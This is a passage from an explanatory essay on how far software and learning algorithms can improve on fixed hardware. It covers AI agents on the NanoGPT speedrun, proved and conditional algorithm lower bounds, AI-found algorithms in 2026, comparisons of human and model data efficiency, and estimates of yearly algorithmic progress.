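Prime Intellect ran the test again in August with newer models and no internet access. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the human record had fallen to 2,600. The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. It saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over the following week or so. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

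These results fit Jones's model with a maximum quite well. Agents that mainly recombine known parts will get close to the best those parts allow, and then their gains will shrink. To go further, they would have to find new parts themselves or get them from people. The agents' performance in August doesn't show that they can't find new parts themselves, since each run lasted less than about nine days and newer models did much better than older ones.

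### What a longer record would have to show

If the ceiling is far away, each doubling of the number of successful ideas should keep multiplying speed by a similar factor. If the ceiling is near, that factor should fall towards 1 and stay there, even as agents test many more combinations and people add new kinds of parts. One slow year would not show that the ceiling is near, because the contest has already recovered from two slow periods.

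No record of this kind could show that efficiency has no ceiling. The series with 1/k^1.1 has one, yet going from 80 ideas to 160 multiplies efficiency by 1.54, and going from 160 to 320 still multiplies it by 1.49. The speedrun's last three factors were 1.3, 1.7 and 12, which vary too much to reveal such a gradual decline.

The record would also have to include failed attempts. METR points out that the official history leaves them out, so steady gains could hide a rapidly growing amount of work. In runs that last only a few seconds, starting the software and loading the data take up a larger share of the time. The record time could therefore stop falling while the learning algorithm was still improving, so contestants should count FLOP and training tokens as well as seconds.

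## What computer science has proved about the best possible algorithms

A proof can sometimes show the limit of improvement, which a record of past improvements can't. Since about the 1970s, computer scientists have tried to work out the fewest steps any algorithm could take to solve problems with an exactly defined answer, such as sorting a list. They call this minimum a lower bound. They have proved some lower bounds and derived others from unproved assumptions. They believed many more only because nobody had found a faster algorithm. In autumn 2026, AI systems overturned several beliefs and assumptions that had stood for decades.

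### A limit with a short proof

Lower bounds are hard to prove because the proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Sorting has an unusually short proof. Suppose a program can learn about a list only by comparing two items at a time. A list of n different items can come in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the program has to tell them all apart, because each needs a different rearrangement. Every comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᵏ orders. The number of comparisons must therefore satisfy

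$$k \ge \log_2(n!) \approx n\log_2 n - 1.44\,n$$

Three items can be in six different orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only four of them, so sorting three items sometimes takes a third comparison. By the same reasoning, sorting a million items takes at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Mergesort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them, never takes more than 18.95 million. No method that sorts by comparing items can improve on mergesort's worst case for a million items by more than about 2.4%.

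The proof applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. A program can sort exam marks from 0 to 100 without comparing any two of them, by counting how often each mark occurs and writing out the sorted list from the counts. This takes only a few steps per item, however long the list is.

For many problems, the only proved limit is the time needed to read the input. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) reports that this was still true of matrix multiplication, although researchers had been looking for the best method since the 1960s.

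### Limits that rest on assumptions

When researchers can't prove a bound outright, they often show that a faster algorithm for one problem would solve another problem faster than anyone thinks possible. One example is edit distance, the fewest single-character changes that turn one string into another. "Prediction" and "predilection" are two insertions apart. An algorithm from 1968 finds the edit distance between two strings of length n in about n² steps. In 2015 two teams proved that any algorithm with a lower exponent would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis.

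That hypothesis concerns satisfiability, the problem of setting n switches so that they satisfy a list of rules. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm can do substantially better than trying them all. The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis is the weaker claim that, although shortcuts may exist, the running time must still grow exponentially with the number of switches, even if each rule involves only three of them.

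In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the weaker hypothesis, and therefore the stronger one. Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this removes the basis of every lower bound that depends on either. Edit distance may still need n² steps, but the 2015 proofs no longer give a reason to think so.

Szeider also calculated how large an input must be before the new algorithm saves any work. The algorithm tries every setting when there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so on any input that a computer could store, the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search.

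### How close textbook algorithms are to their limits

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to survey 113 problems that textbook authors considered important. They compared each problem's first known algorithm with later ones that always give the exact answer. Just under half of the problems had seen little or no improvement, even on large inputs. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a faster algorithm had replaced one that took exponential time.

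One of these problems is choosing the best order in which to multiply a chain of matrices. Liu gives an example with matrices of 6 by 5, 5 by 8 and 8 by 4. Starting with the first two takes 432 multiplications, while starting with the last two takes 280. Checking every order takes exponential time, but an algorithm from the early 1980s needs only about n log n steps for a chain of n matrices. In the 1990s researchers proved that this is the best possible growth rate.

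The typical gain depended heavily on the size of the input. For inputs of a thousand items, the median problem improved by 6% a year, and only 18% of problems improved faster than computer hardware. For inputs of a billion items, the median problem improved by 28% a year, and 43% of problems improved faster than hardware. A task with a fixed input size therefore benefits only from the gain at that size.

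Progress on these problems has slowed. Researchers found better algorithms for about a third of them in the 1970s but only 7% in the 2010s. Liu looked for lower bounds on the same 113 problems to see whether further improvement was possible. For 64% of them, the best known algorithm matched the lower bound, and for another 15% the gap was smaller than a factor of n. An exponential improvement could still be possible for only 4 problems.

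These figures probably overstate how close the problems are to being settled. Liu ignored constant factors, as computer scientists usually do, so an algorithm can count as optimal and still take ten times as many steps as necessary. About 15% of the lower bounds were conditional, including all those proved after the 2000s. Some depended on the hypothesis that OpenAI's model has since refuted. Most of the others depend on P ≠ NP, the unproved assumption that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. A later paper by the same group, *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), puts the share of problems with optimal algorithms at around half.

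### The results of autumn 2026

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The standard algorithm takes about n² steps, and decades of work had reduced this only by factors that depend on the logarithm of n. Finding the shortest route between every pair of n places takes about n³ steps, and nobody had lowered that exponent either. Many researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and used these two assumptions to derive lower bounds for other problems.

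*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions, with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's AI model Claude found the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

Earlier researchers had shown how to convert both problems into a question about triangles in a network, in order to show that the triangle question was hard. Claude found a fast algorithm for one version of that question, and the same conversions produced faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and dozens of related problems. The algorithm modifies a method of multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Coppersmith's method calculates every entry of the result, but the triangle question needs only some of them, so the new algorithm skips the steps that contribute only to the others.

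This is the kind of recombination that Weitzman and Jones describe. The matrix method was more than forty years old, and researchers had published the main conversions by 2020. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had previously tried similar approaches with other matrix methods, without success.

Multiplication of very large whole numbers also had a widely accepted limit. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps for n digits. Faster methods use the Fourier transform, which converts a list of values into the strengths of the frequencies that make it up. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) gives the example of 1,234 × 5,678, in which a program transforms both lists of digits, multiplies them position by position, reverses the transform and carries the tens to get 7,006,652. The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, does each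 conversion in only about n log n steps for n values.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the fastest way to multiply two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n log n steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven found an algorithm in 2019 that achieves this. At about the same time, as cp4space's *Complexity of integer multiplication almost solved* reports, another team derived a matching lower bound from a conjecture about sending data through networks. The question looked nearly settled until October 2026, when OpenAI published an algorithm that takes slightly fewer than n log n steps. Either the network conjecture is false, or the algorithm runs on a kind of machine that the lower bound doesn't cover.

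OpenAI also published a Fourier transform that was faster than the FFT, though Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called it faster only "in some VERY theoretical sense". Others soon improved it. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, lowered the power of the logarithm, which is 1 for the FFT, to about 0.99698. This was 6 billionths below the previous record for that construction. Such a small step might have suggested that the limit was close.

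On November 24, OpenAI lowered the power to one half with a method that takes about n√(log n) operations, and proved a matching lower bound. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that both results apply to linear circuits, in which each operation multiplies two existing values by constants and adds the results. To prove the lower bound, OpenAI's model showed that the matrix computed by any small linear circuit is the sum of a matrix with a simple structure and a few corrections. The matrix of the Fourier transform can't be split up this way, so any linear circuit that computes it needs at least about n√(log n) operations.

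The same day, OpenAI proved that the best exponent for multiplying n-by-n matrices is 9/4. This time the accepted view had overestimated how far algorithms could improve. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2.

None of these results contradicts a proved bound. Researchers had proved that 3SUM takes n² steps if a program learns about the numbers only by testing three at a time, but the new algorithm isn't restricted to such tests. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that a Fourier transform needs n log n operations if no constant in the circuit is larger than 1. OpenAI's faster circuits must therefore use larger constants, which could magnify rounding errors on a real machine.

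### What the faster algorithms are worth

The table converts the exponents into gains for inputs of a realistic size. It compares the new growth rates with the standard ones for the first, second and fourth problems, and with the previous record for matrices.

| Problem and size | Earlier growth | New growth | Gain, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, a billion numbers | n² | n^1.9992 | 1.7% |
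| Shortest paths, a million places | n³ | n^2.9995 | 0.7% |
| Matrix multiplication, 16,384 rows and columns | n^2.372 | n^2.25 | 3.3 times |
| Fourier transform, 2³⁰ (about a billion) values | n log n | n√(log n) | 5.5 times |

On a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM algorithm is no faster than the standard one if its constant factor is 2% larger. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constants as "enormous". Even ignoring constants, the new algorithm would be twice as fast only on lists of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. They also found algorithms with slightly better exponents but left them out because they were much more complicated.

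The shortest-path result looks even smaller beside an earlier algorithm that didn't change the exponent. That algorithm, published by Ryan Williams in 2018, saves a factor of roughly 2^√(log n). If the constant multiplying √(log n) is 1, the saving for a million places is about 22-fold, and the new algorithm would overtake it only with more than 2^4,000,000 places.

Only matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform show a noticeable gain in the table, and OpenAI also proved that the growth rate for both can hardly fall any further. But the Fourier result counts only arithmetic, and real machines spend much of their time moving data. Maier expects scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT.

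Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if its constants are so large that it gives no benefit at any practical input size. Most of the recent AI discoveries are galactic, according to vitalik.eth, but textbook algorithms usually aren't. Sherry and Thompson could count the actual steps of the first and last algorithms for 65% of their problems, and including the constants barely changed the gains. They mention matrix multiplication as an exception because, as far as they know, nobody has implemented the methods with the lowest exponents.

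Decades of failure to find a faster algorithm were therefore poor evidence that none existed, though they were better evidence that nobody would find one that made much difference on inputs of ordinary size. The autumn results are also a selected sample, because failed attempts to beat a supposed limit rarely make the news.

### When a near answer is enough

Accepting a slightly wrong answer sometimes allows much larger gains. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through a set of stops. Li and colleagues report that solving one case with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time. An approximate algorithm can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

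In a survey of 118 textbook problems, between a quarter and a third of those that are intractable to solve exactly have approximate algorithms that run in polynomial time. Of the problems with useful approximate algorithms, 75% have one that can get as close to the right answer as the user likes, given more computation.

But only about 20% of the problems have benefited from approximation, and 85 to 90% show no noticeable speed-up at the input sizes the survey considered. Some problems can't be approximated because the answer is yes or no. Others are hard even to approximate. In the set cover problem, the task is to cover n items using as few of the available groups as possible. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer substantially better than ln n times the minimum. For a million items, that is about 14 times as many groups as necessary.

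### Why learning is different

A language model's task is to predict text, and only examples define that task, so nobody can list and count the possible cases, which is how the bound for sorting is proved. The bounds that do apply, such as the entropy of the text and the number of examples a learner needs, don't determine how much computation it takes to find the patterns. Researchers believe that finding some patterns, such as planted cliques, takes far more computation than the data alone would require, but they rely on unproved assumptions much like those that failed in 2026.

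Most bounds in this field also describe how the work grows with the size of the input. But a fixed task has only one size, so constant factors matter as much as exponents. Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it had a lower growth rate. By that standard, a training method that needed 44 times fewer operations at every size would not have counted. The lack of improvement on half the textbook problems is therefore weak evidence that learning algorithms will stop improving.

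Li and colleagues are more pessimistic about approximation. A neural network of a given size performs a fixed number of operations each time it runs, so it can only approximate the answers to problems that need more. Few textbook problems have good approximate algorithms, so Li and colleagues doubt that deep learning will find good approximations for everything people want from it.

This is a fair warning about reliability, but a learned program can probably do more than it suggests. The survey considers guarantees that hold for every possible input. A language model needs to do well only on the kind of text it receives, and typical cases can be much easier than the worst. For example, every known exact algorithm for finding the shortest tour takes exponential time in the worst case, yet specialists still found the best tour of the 85,900 stops.

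A developer can also change the steps a program takes to reach its answer. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and the exponent of 9/4 limits how little computation large multiplications can take, but not how many of them a model has to do. DeepSeek-V3, for example, avoids most of the computation for each token by skipping multiplications rather than by using a faster method to do them.

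## Whether people learn from less data because they have a better algorithm

People learn to talk, drive and do research from far less data than AI systems use. This is often taken as proof that much better learning algorithms exist. If a better algorithm explains the difference, software could improve a great deal without new hardware. But people may instead start with more knowledge, take in more data than a word count suggests, or do far more computation on each thing they see.

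### The size of the gap

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A training set of 50 trillion tokens is 250,000 times the person's total, though Patel puts the ratio at close to a million.

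Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Even if the 16 years before that count as training, he thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars.

Samuel Knoche argues in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) that most such comparisons are unfair, and gives mileages that allow a rough check. Waymo's cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles, which is nearly 7 million hours at 30 miles an hour. That is only about 70 times the roughly 93,000 hours a 16-year-old has been awake, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software steering, which at the same speed is about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours, but Tesla presumably trains on only part of this.

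Games are among the tasks where AI systems need the most experience relative to people. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in well under a year. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then played against itself for 13,300 years of game time before it reached the top rank.

### Whether larger models would close the gap

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from each token, but the scaling law for language models limits how much size can help, so a model as large as the brain might still not learn as quickly as a person.

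The law's two error terms are A/N^a for size and B/D^b for data. Suppose a developer has split a training budget between parameters and data in the best way. Then 1% more parameters must reduce the error by as much as 1% more data, because otherwise the developer could do better by moving some of the budget from one to the other. This means that

$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

so the error from size is b/a times the error from lack of data. With unlimited parameters, the error from size disappears, and the error from lack of data can grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the total is back where it started. The data needed therefore falls by a factor of

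$$\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

The saving doesn't depend on A, B or the budget, so it is the same for small and large training runs. The original exponents give a factor of between 8 and 9. Besiroglu and colleagues published a corrected fit in 2024 with exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which gives a factor of about 7. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

A model the size of the brain would get only part of this saving. In the original fit, going from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters cuts the data needed by a factor of 4.5. Each token then takes 20 times as much computation, so training takes more than four times as much in total.

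The factor of 7 to 9 applies to a model of the best size for its budget. Developers often train smaller models on extra data, and extra parameters would reduce the data those models need by a larger factor. If a model is a tenth of the best size and has learned from ten times as much data, unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs about 200-fold, which is still far short of a factor of 250,000.

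A more serious objection is that the law describes only models trained in the standard way. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), by the essayist Gwern, suggests that the brain is an enormous network that learns from a small, varied set of experiences and makes large adjustments after each one. Gwern proposes training models with trillions of parameters like this, for relatively few steps, but thinks the idea is unlikely to be right. The experiments with scarce text are better evidence, because repeated training and averaging many models matched a standard method that had about 13 times as much data. Patel's calculation is a good argument that size alone won't close the gap, but it doesn't show what a different training method would do.

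### What people know before they start

Knoche thinks the most striking comparisons are between an experienced person and a network that starts from nothing. A teenager taking driving lessons can already recognise a pedestrian and guess what a ball rolling into the road might mean.

In an experiment that Knoche cites, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a simple platform game and made versions without the cues that people normally rely on. In one version, keys, ladders and monsters were plain blocks. Others used textures to hide which surfaces a player could stand on, or turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled sideways. When the researchers masked the main cues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising sequences of moves.

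Removing most of these cues barely affected a learning program that played a smaller version of the game, because it had never used them. It did learn more slowly when things that behaved the same way no longer looked similar.

The experiment shows that familiar cues can make people about ten times faster, which explains only a small part of a gap in the thousands. But the masked game removed only some of what people already knew. As Knoche points out, they could still see shapes, find their way around and expect objects to persist, and nobody has found a way to remove those abilities for a test.

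Researchers can also give the knowledge to the program directly. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built a system that started with general ideas of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people do. Byrnes replied in the discussion of Knoche's essay that this system doesn't use deep learning, so it can't show what deep learning would do with the same head start. His objection is reasonable, but the result suggests that a fairly short list of assumptions can replace a lot of practice.

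Newborn animals allow a cleaner comparison because they have little experience. Gwern cites a 2023 study of chicks raised in a chamber where screens showed virtual objects. Researchers trained networks on a simulation of what the chicks had seen, and the networks, like the chicks, learned to recognise objects from new angles. In this narrow task, at least, the chicks did not obviously need less data than the networks.

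### What the genome can hold

Some of a person's head start comes from evolution, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. Its 6 billion bits come to 0.75 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that each brain still has to learn its own connections.

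This argument is convincing, but a small amount of inherited knowledge could still save a lot of experience. By the scaling law, even an ideal learner would have to read about 3.4 billion tokens to get 6 billion bits of information, the genome's full capacity, from text. That is 17 times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood. If only a tenth of the genome concerns the brain, the learner would still have to read about 140 million tokens, most of what a person encounters in childhood. Today's models are not ideal learners, so the same knowledge would save them more reading.

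Inherited knowledge and a better algorithm are also hard to tell apart, because either one would count as better software on a fixed machine. In both cases, developers have to rediscover what evolution produced. Knoche thinks simple drives such as curiosity may be easy to find, but that others took evolution hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, and developers would need some substitute for that process.

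### Sight, hearing and touch

Children also learn from much more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more than 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model reads. Knoche reworked the estimate with lower figures for the optic nerve. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres that carry roughly 10 bits a second each. Knoche counts the second eye as adding only 20%, because the two eyes see much the same thing, and a 12-year-old has been awake for about 2 × 10⁸ seconds:

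$$10^{6} \times 10 \times 1.2 \times (2\times 10^{8}) = 2.4\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

A model trained on 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits each, has received 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much data.

Critics reply that most sensory input is repetition. Someone who sits at a desk for an hour sees almost the same picture throughout, and Gwern notes that image models need only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens to represent a picture. Patel estimates that a person's senses take in the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A model trained on 50 trillion tokens would then use between a hundred and a few thousand times as much data as a person.

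Patel, Gwern and Byrnes all add that people born blind or deaf reach normal general intelligence. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, so someone born blind misses nearly all of it. He thinks any chart comparing people with models should include blind and deafblind people and count the images that models train on.

This is strong evidence that people don't need a huge volume of visual data to become intelligent, but it doesn't restore the original gap. If vision supplies 99% of Knoche's total, a blind child still receives about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, around a seventh of what the model's text contains. The case for a large gap therefore depends more on how repetitive sensory data is than on the evidence from blind people.

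People also learn from more than words. At 4 bits each, 200 million tokens carry at most 800 million bits, less than 1% of the 10¹¹ bits that Byrnes allows for everything a person has learned. If people know close to that much, they learned nearly all of it from sources other than language.

Children might also need less data because they choose what to look at. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer of them. Gwern doubts that this explains much, because children often choose badly. They will watch the same video hundreds of times, and they explore a new game more or less at random.

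### Practice in the imagination

A learner can also get more from each experience by building a model of the world and practising inside it. Knoche thinks the brain does this and that today's language models mostly don't.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues published EfficientZero V2, a program that learns to predict what its actions will do, simulates several before each move, and revisits old experience as its predictions improve. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline and its average was 2.43 times. The baseline comes from professional game testers with about two hours of practice.

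EfficientZero V2's results varied widely around the average. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, mostly ones that reward quick reactions. In Private Eye, where a player has to search for a long time before earning anything, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people. This fits the results from the masked platform game. A program that starts from scratch can learn reflexes as fast as a person, but it lacks the knowledge people use to decide where to look.

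Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applied the method to a much richer game. It learned a simulation of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised inside the simulation. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of decisions in a row, and Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it without playing the real game. It also did much better than an earlier approach that used 100 times as much data. When the researchers removed the record of key presses and mouse movements from all but 100 of the 2,500 hours, the simulation predicted the effects of actions nearly as well.

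Byrnes doesn't think such results make programs as efficient as people. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Suppose someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest. Byrnes would find that interesting but would still care about the 40 million. A person who replays a chess game in their head is not paying attention to anything else, so imagined practice takes time they could have spent on real experience. One reader suggested that people might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

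Byrnes is probably right about this for the purpose of comparing algorithms. A learner driver may go over a lesson in bed, but can't fit millions of hours of imagined driving around 20 hours of lessons. On a fixed machine, imagined practice takes computation just as real practice does.

Byrnes and Knoche also disagree about driving. Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 20 or 30 hours of lessons with a fleet's mileage. But he says nobody has a general learning algorithm that could explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read for the equivalent of 18 years, and then learn to drive from 30 hours in a real car. If one existed, he says, a company would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

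Knoche replies that the result might be too big for a car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while the brain has several thousand times as many synapses. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving and some ordinary refinements, could learn to drive as well as a person. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer. But Knoche accepts that learning to drive the way people do will take a few ideas that are still missing, so the two disagree more about how much hardware better algorithms would need than about whether such algorithms exist.

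### Learning a new skill after training

Patel argues that prior knowledge alone doesn't explain why people learn efficiently, because a model that has read most of the internet still doesn't pick up new skills quickly. Developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. A model in training also generates hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

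The same difference appears in robotics. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but according to Patel their robots still can't do complicated, open-ended work.

Knoche points to cases where trained models learn quickly. A frontier model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or the conventions of a large program within a single session. But the model keeps what it has learned only while the material is in its context. To make a skill permanent, developers have to change the model's parameters, and this is the step that uses so many examples.

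We also can't infer how much data models need from how much developers use. Patel himself says that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training pays. Knoche makes a similar point about text, which has been so plentiful that developers had little reason to get more out of each page. The comparison with a hundred professors is the best argument that prior knowledge doesn't explain everything, but nobody has measured how far developers could reduce the data they use if they tried.

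### Training on a child's share of text

In the BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, contestants train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, or at most 10 million in a smaller track.

The usual test of grammar is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences, one correct and one with a mistake, such as "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, found that the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score a little under 90%, and the combined judgement of 20 people reaches 96%.

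With ten times as much text, GPT-BERT's error rate fell from 19% to 14%. If it kept falling at that pace, the model would reach 90% accuracy with about 1.3 billion words, about 25 times the 50 million that a child has heard by age five. Two data points are a weak basis for a trend, but they suggest that the gap for everyday grammar is far smaller than a factor of 250,000.

A version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of constructions that children master despite seldom hearing them. It did barely better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Because more text made no difference there, the model probably lacks something that children have, whether an inherited bias or a better way to learn.

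Better material doesn't seem to explain why people learn from less data. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues report, models learned grammar as well from Wikipedia as from transcripts of conversations with children. Contestants in the BabyLM Challenge have also tried putting easy text first, as in a school curriculum. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was again the most popular approach in 2025, but that new architectures and training objectives worked best.

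Some of the 2025 models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, although developers train models like Llama on trillions of tokens. The extra text therefore mostly improves abilities other than basic grammar. One of these is the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which Knoche cites as evidence of efficient learning. Charpentier and colleagues couldn't test their contestants with such examples, and they cite research showing that a mechanism this ability needs develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than ten times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood.

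Repetition makes these results look somewhat better than they are. A child hears most sentences once, but GPT-BERT got its scores in a round with no limit on how many times a model could train on the same text. The organisers noticed that models trained for more passes did better, and since 2025 they have allowed at most ten. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that contestants can still use as much computation as they like within those passes. In 2025, models that used more computation did not score clearly higher in either main text track, and no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner on language tasks.

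The 2026 results are no closer to human performance. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score in a new multilingual track was about 81% as of May. On September 8 the leading model in the 10-million-word track came from Qiushi Engine, an automated research system from Zhejiang University described in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Ten of the leading entries scored between 67% and 73% on grammar. They scored 36% to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5%. Children learn about objects by handling them, so this weakness supports Knoche's view that the other senses account for some of children's advantage.

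### Less data but more computation

On a fixed machine, the amount of data matters less than the total computation, which is the number of examples multiplied by the work done on each. An algorithm that learns from a tenth of the data but does ten times as much work per example takes just as long to train.

The brain seems to do a lot of computation per example. At the central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 18 years, or 3 × 10¹⁵ for each of the 200 million words a person learns from. The largest known training run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10¹³ per token if it used 50 trillion tokens. The person therefore learns from 250,000 times less text but does about 300 times as much computation per word, so they use only about 800 times less computation in total. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is also plausible, they use only 8 times less.

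This comparison counts all of the brain's activity as work on language, though much of it goes to seeing and moving. It also leaves out how much more knowledge a frontier model contains than a person does. But it shows that people could learn from far less data while using only modestly less computation.

Knoche expects most future gains in data efficiency to require more computation, as they have in the experiments with scarce text. The warm-up on cellular automata, one of his two main examples of newer techniques, looked like an exception, but that result has not held up well. He doubts that anyone could train a general AI with less than about a thousand times the computing power of today's best gaming card.

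Byrnes thinks one such card might be enough, but he says data efficiency is not his main reason. He relies on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, and he doesn't believe that the brain is just a very large language model. It keeps learning throughout life, plans with a model of the world, and has circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers. If he is right about the brain's computation, people do have a much better algorithm in the sense that matters on fixed hardware, which is that it needs much less computation. The fact that people learn from less data isn't enough to show this, because a learner could need as little data as a person and still need as much computation as today's models.

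Better data efficiency would still let the same machine do more where examples are scarce. Trillions of recorded movements don't exist for a robot to train on, and a research assistant can't read about thousands of projects in a field that has had only ten. For tasks like these, an algorithm that learned ten times as much from each example would be an improvement even if it took ten times as long to process each one.

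## How much past progress was available at a fixed scale of computing

Nearly all measurements of algorithmic progress come from years when developers were also using far more computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If some of the measured gains depended on that growth, a developer working on a single fixed machine would not have gotten all of them. The past rate of progress would then overstate what better software can do for such a machine.

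The measured gains are large. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in image classification between 2012 and 2019 is about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models released between 2012 and 2023 and found a total gain of about 22,000-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the study's lead author, reviewed the later estimates for Epoch AI. His best guess was that software now improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That figure includes gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model.

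### How researchers estimate the rate

The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and see how much less computation newer models need to reach it. But few models perform at exactly the same level, and developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, so a trend line may be based on only a handful of points. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, did about as well and used around five times less computation. Extrapolating from these two models alone, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

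The other method is to fit a formula to data on many models, predicting performance from computation and release date. The formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has objected that they don't, and that the error can bias the estimate in either direction. If small developers publish only models that are unusually good for their size, extra computation will seem to do little for performance, and researchers will credit too much of the improvement over the years to software. They will credit too little to software if the developers with the most computation also have the best software.

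Ho accepts the objection and reports that the true growth rate could be as low as a ninth of the published one. At that rate, the gain from 2012 to 2023 would be about threefold instead of 22,000-fold.

Ho still thinks software becomes several times more efficient each year, partly because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam despite using about as much training computation. That comparison suggests efficiency grows by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. The higher estimates are harder to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly gains would make the newer model's software about a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough for that.

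### Retraining old and new designs

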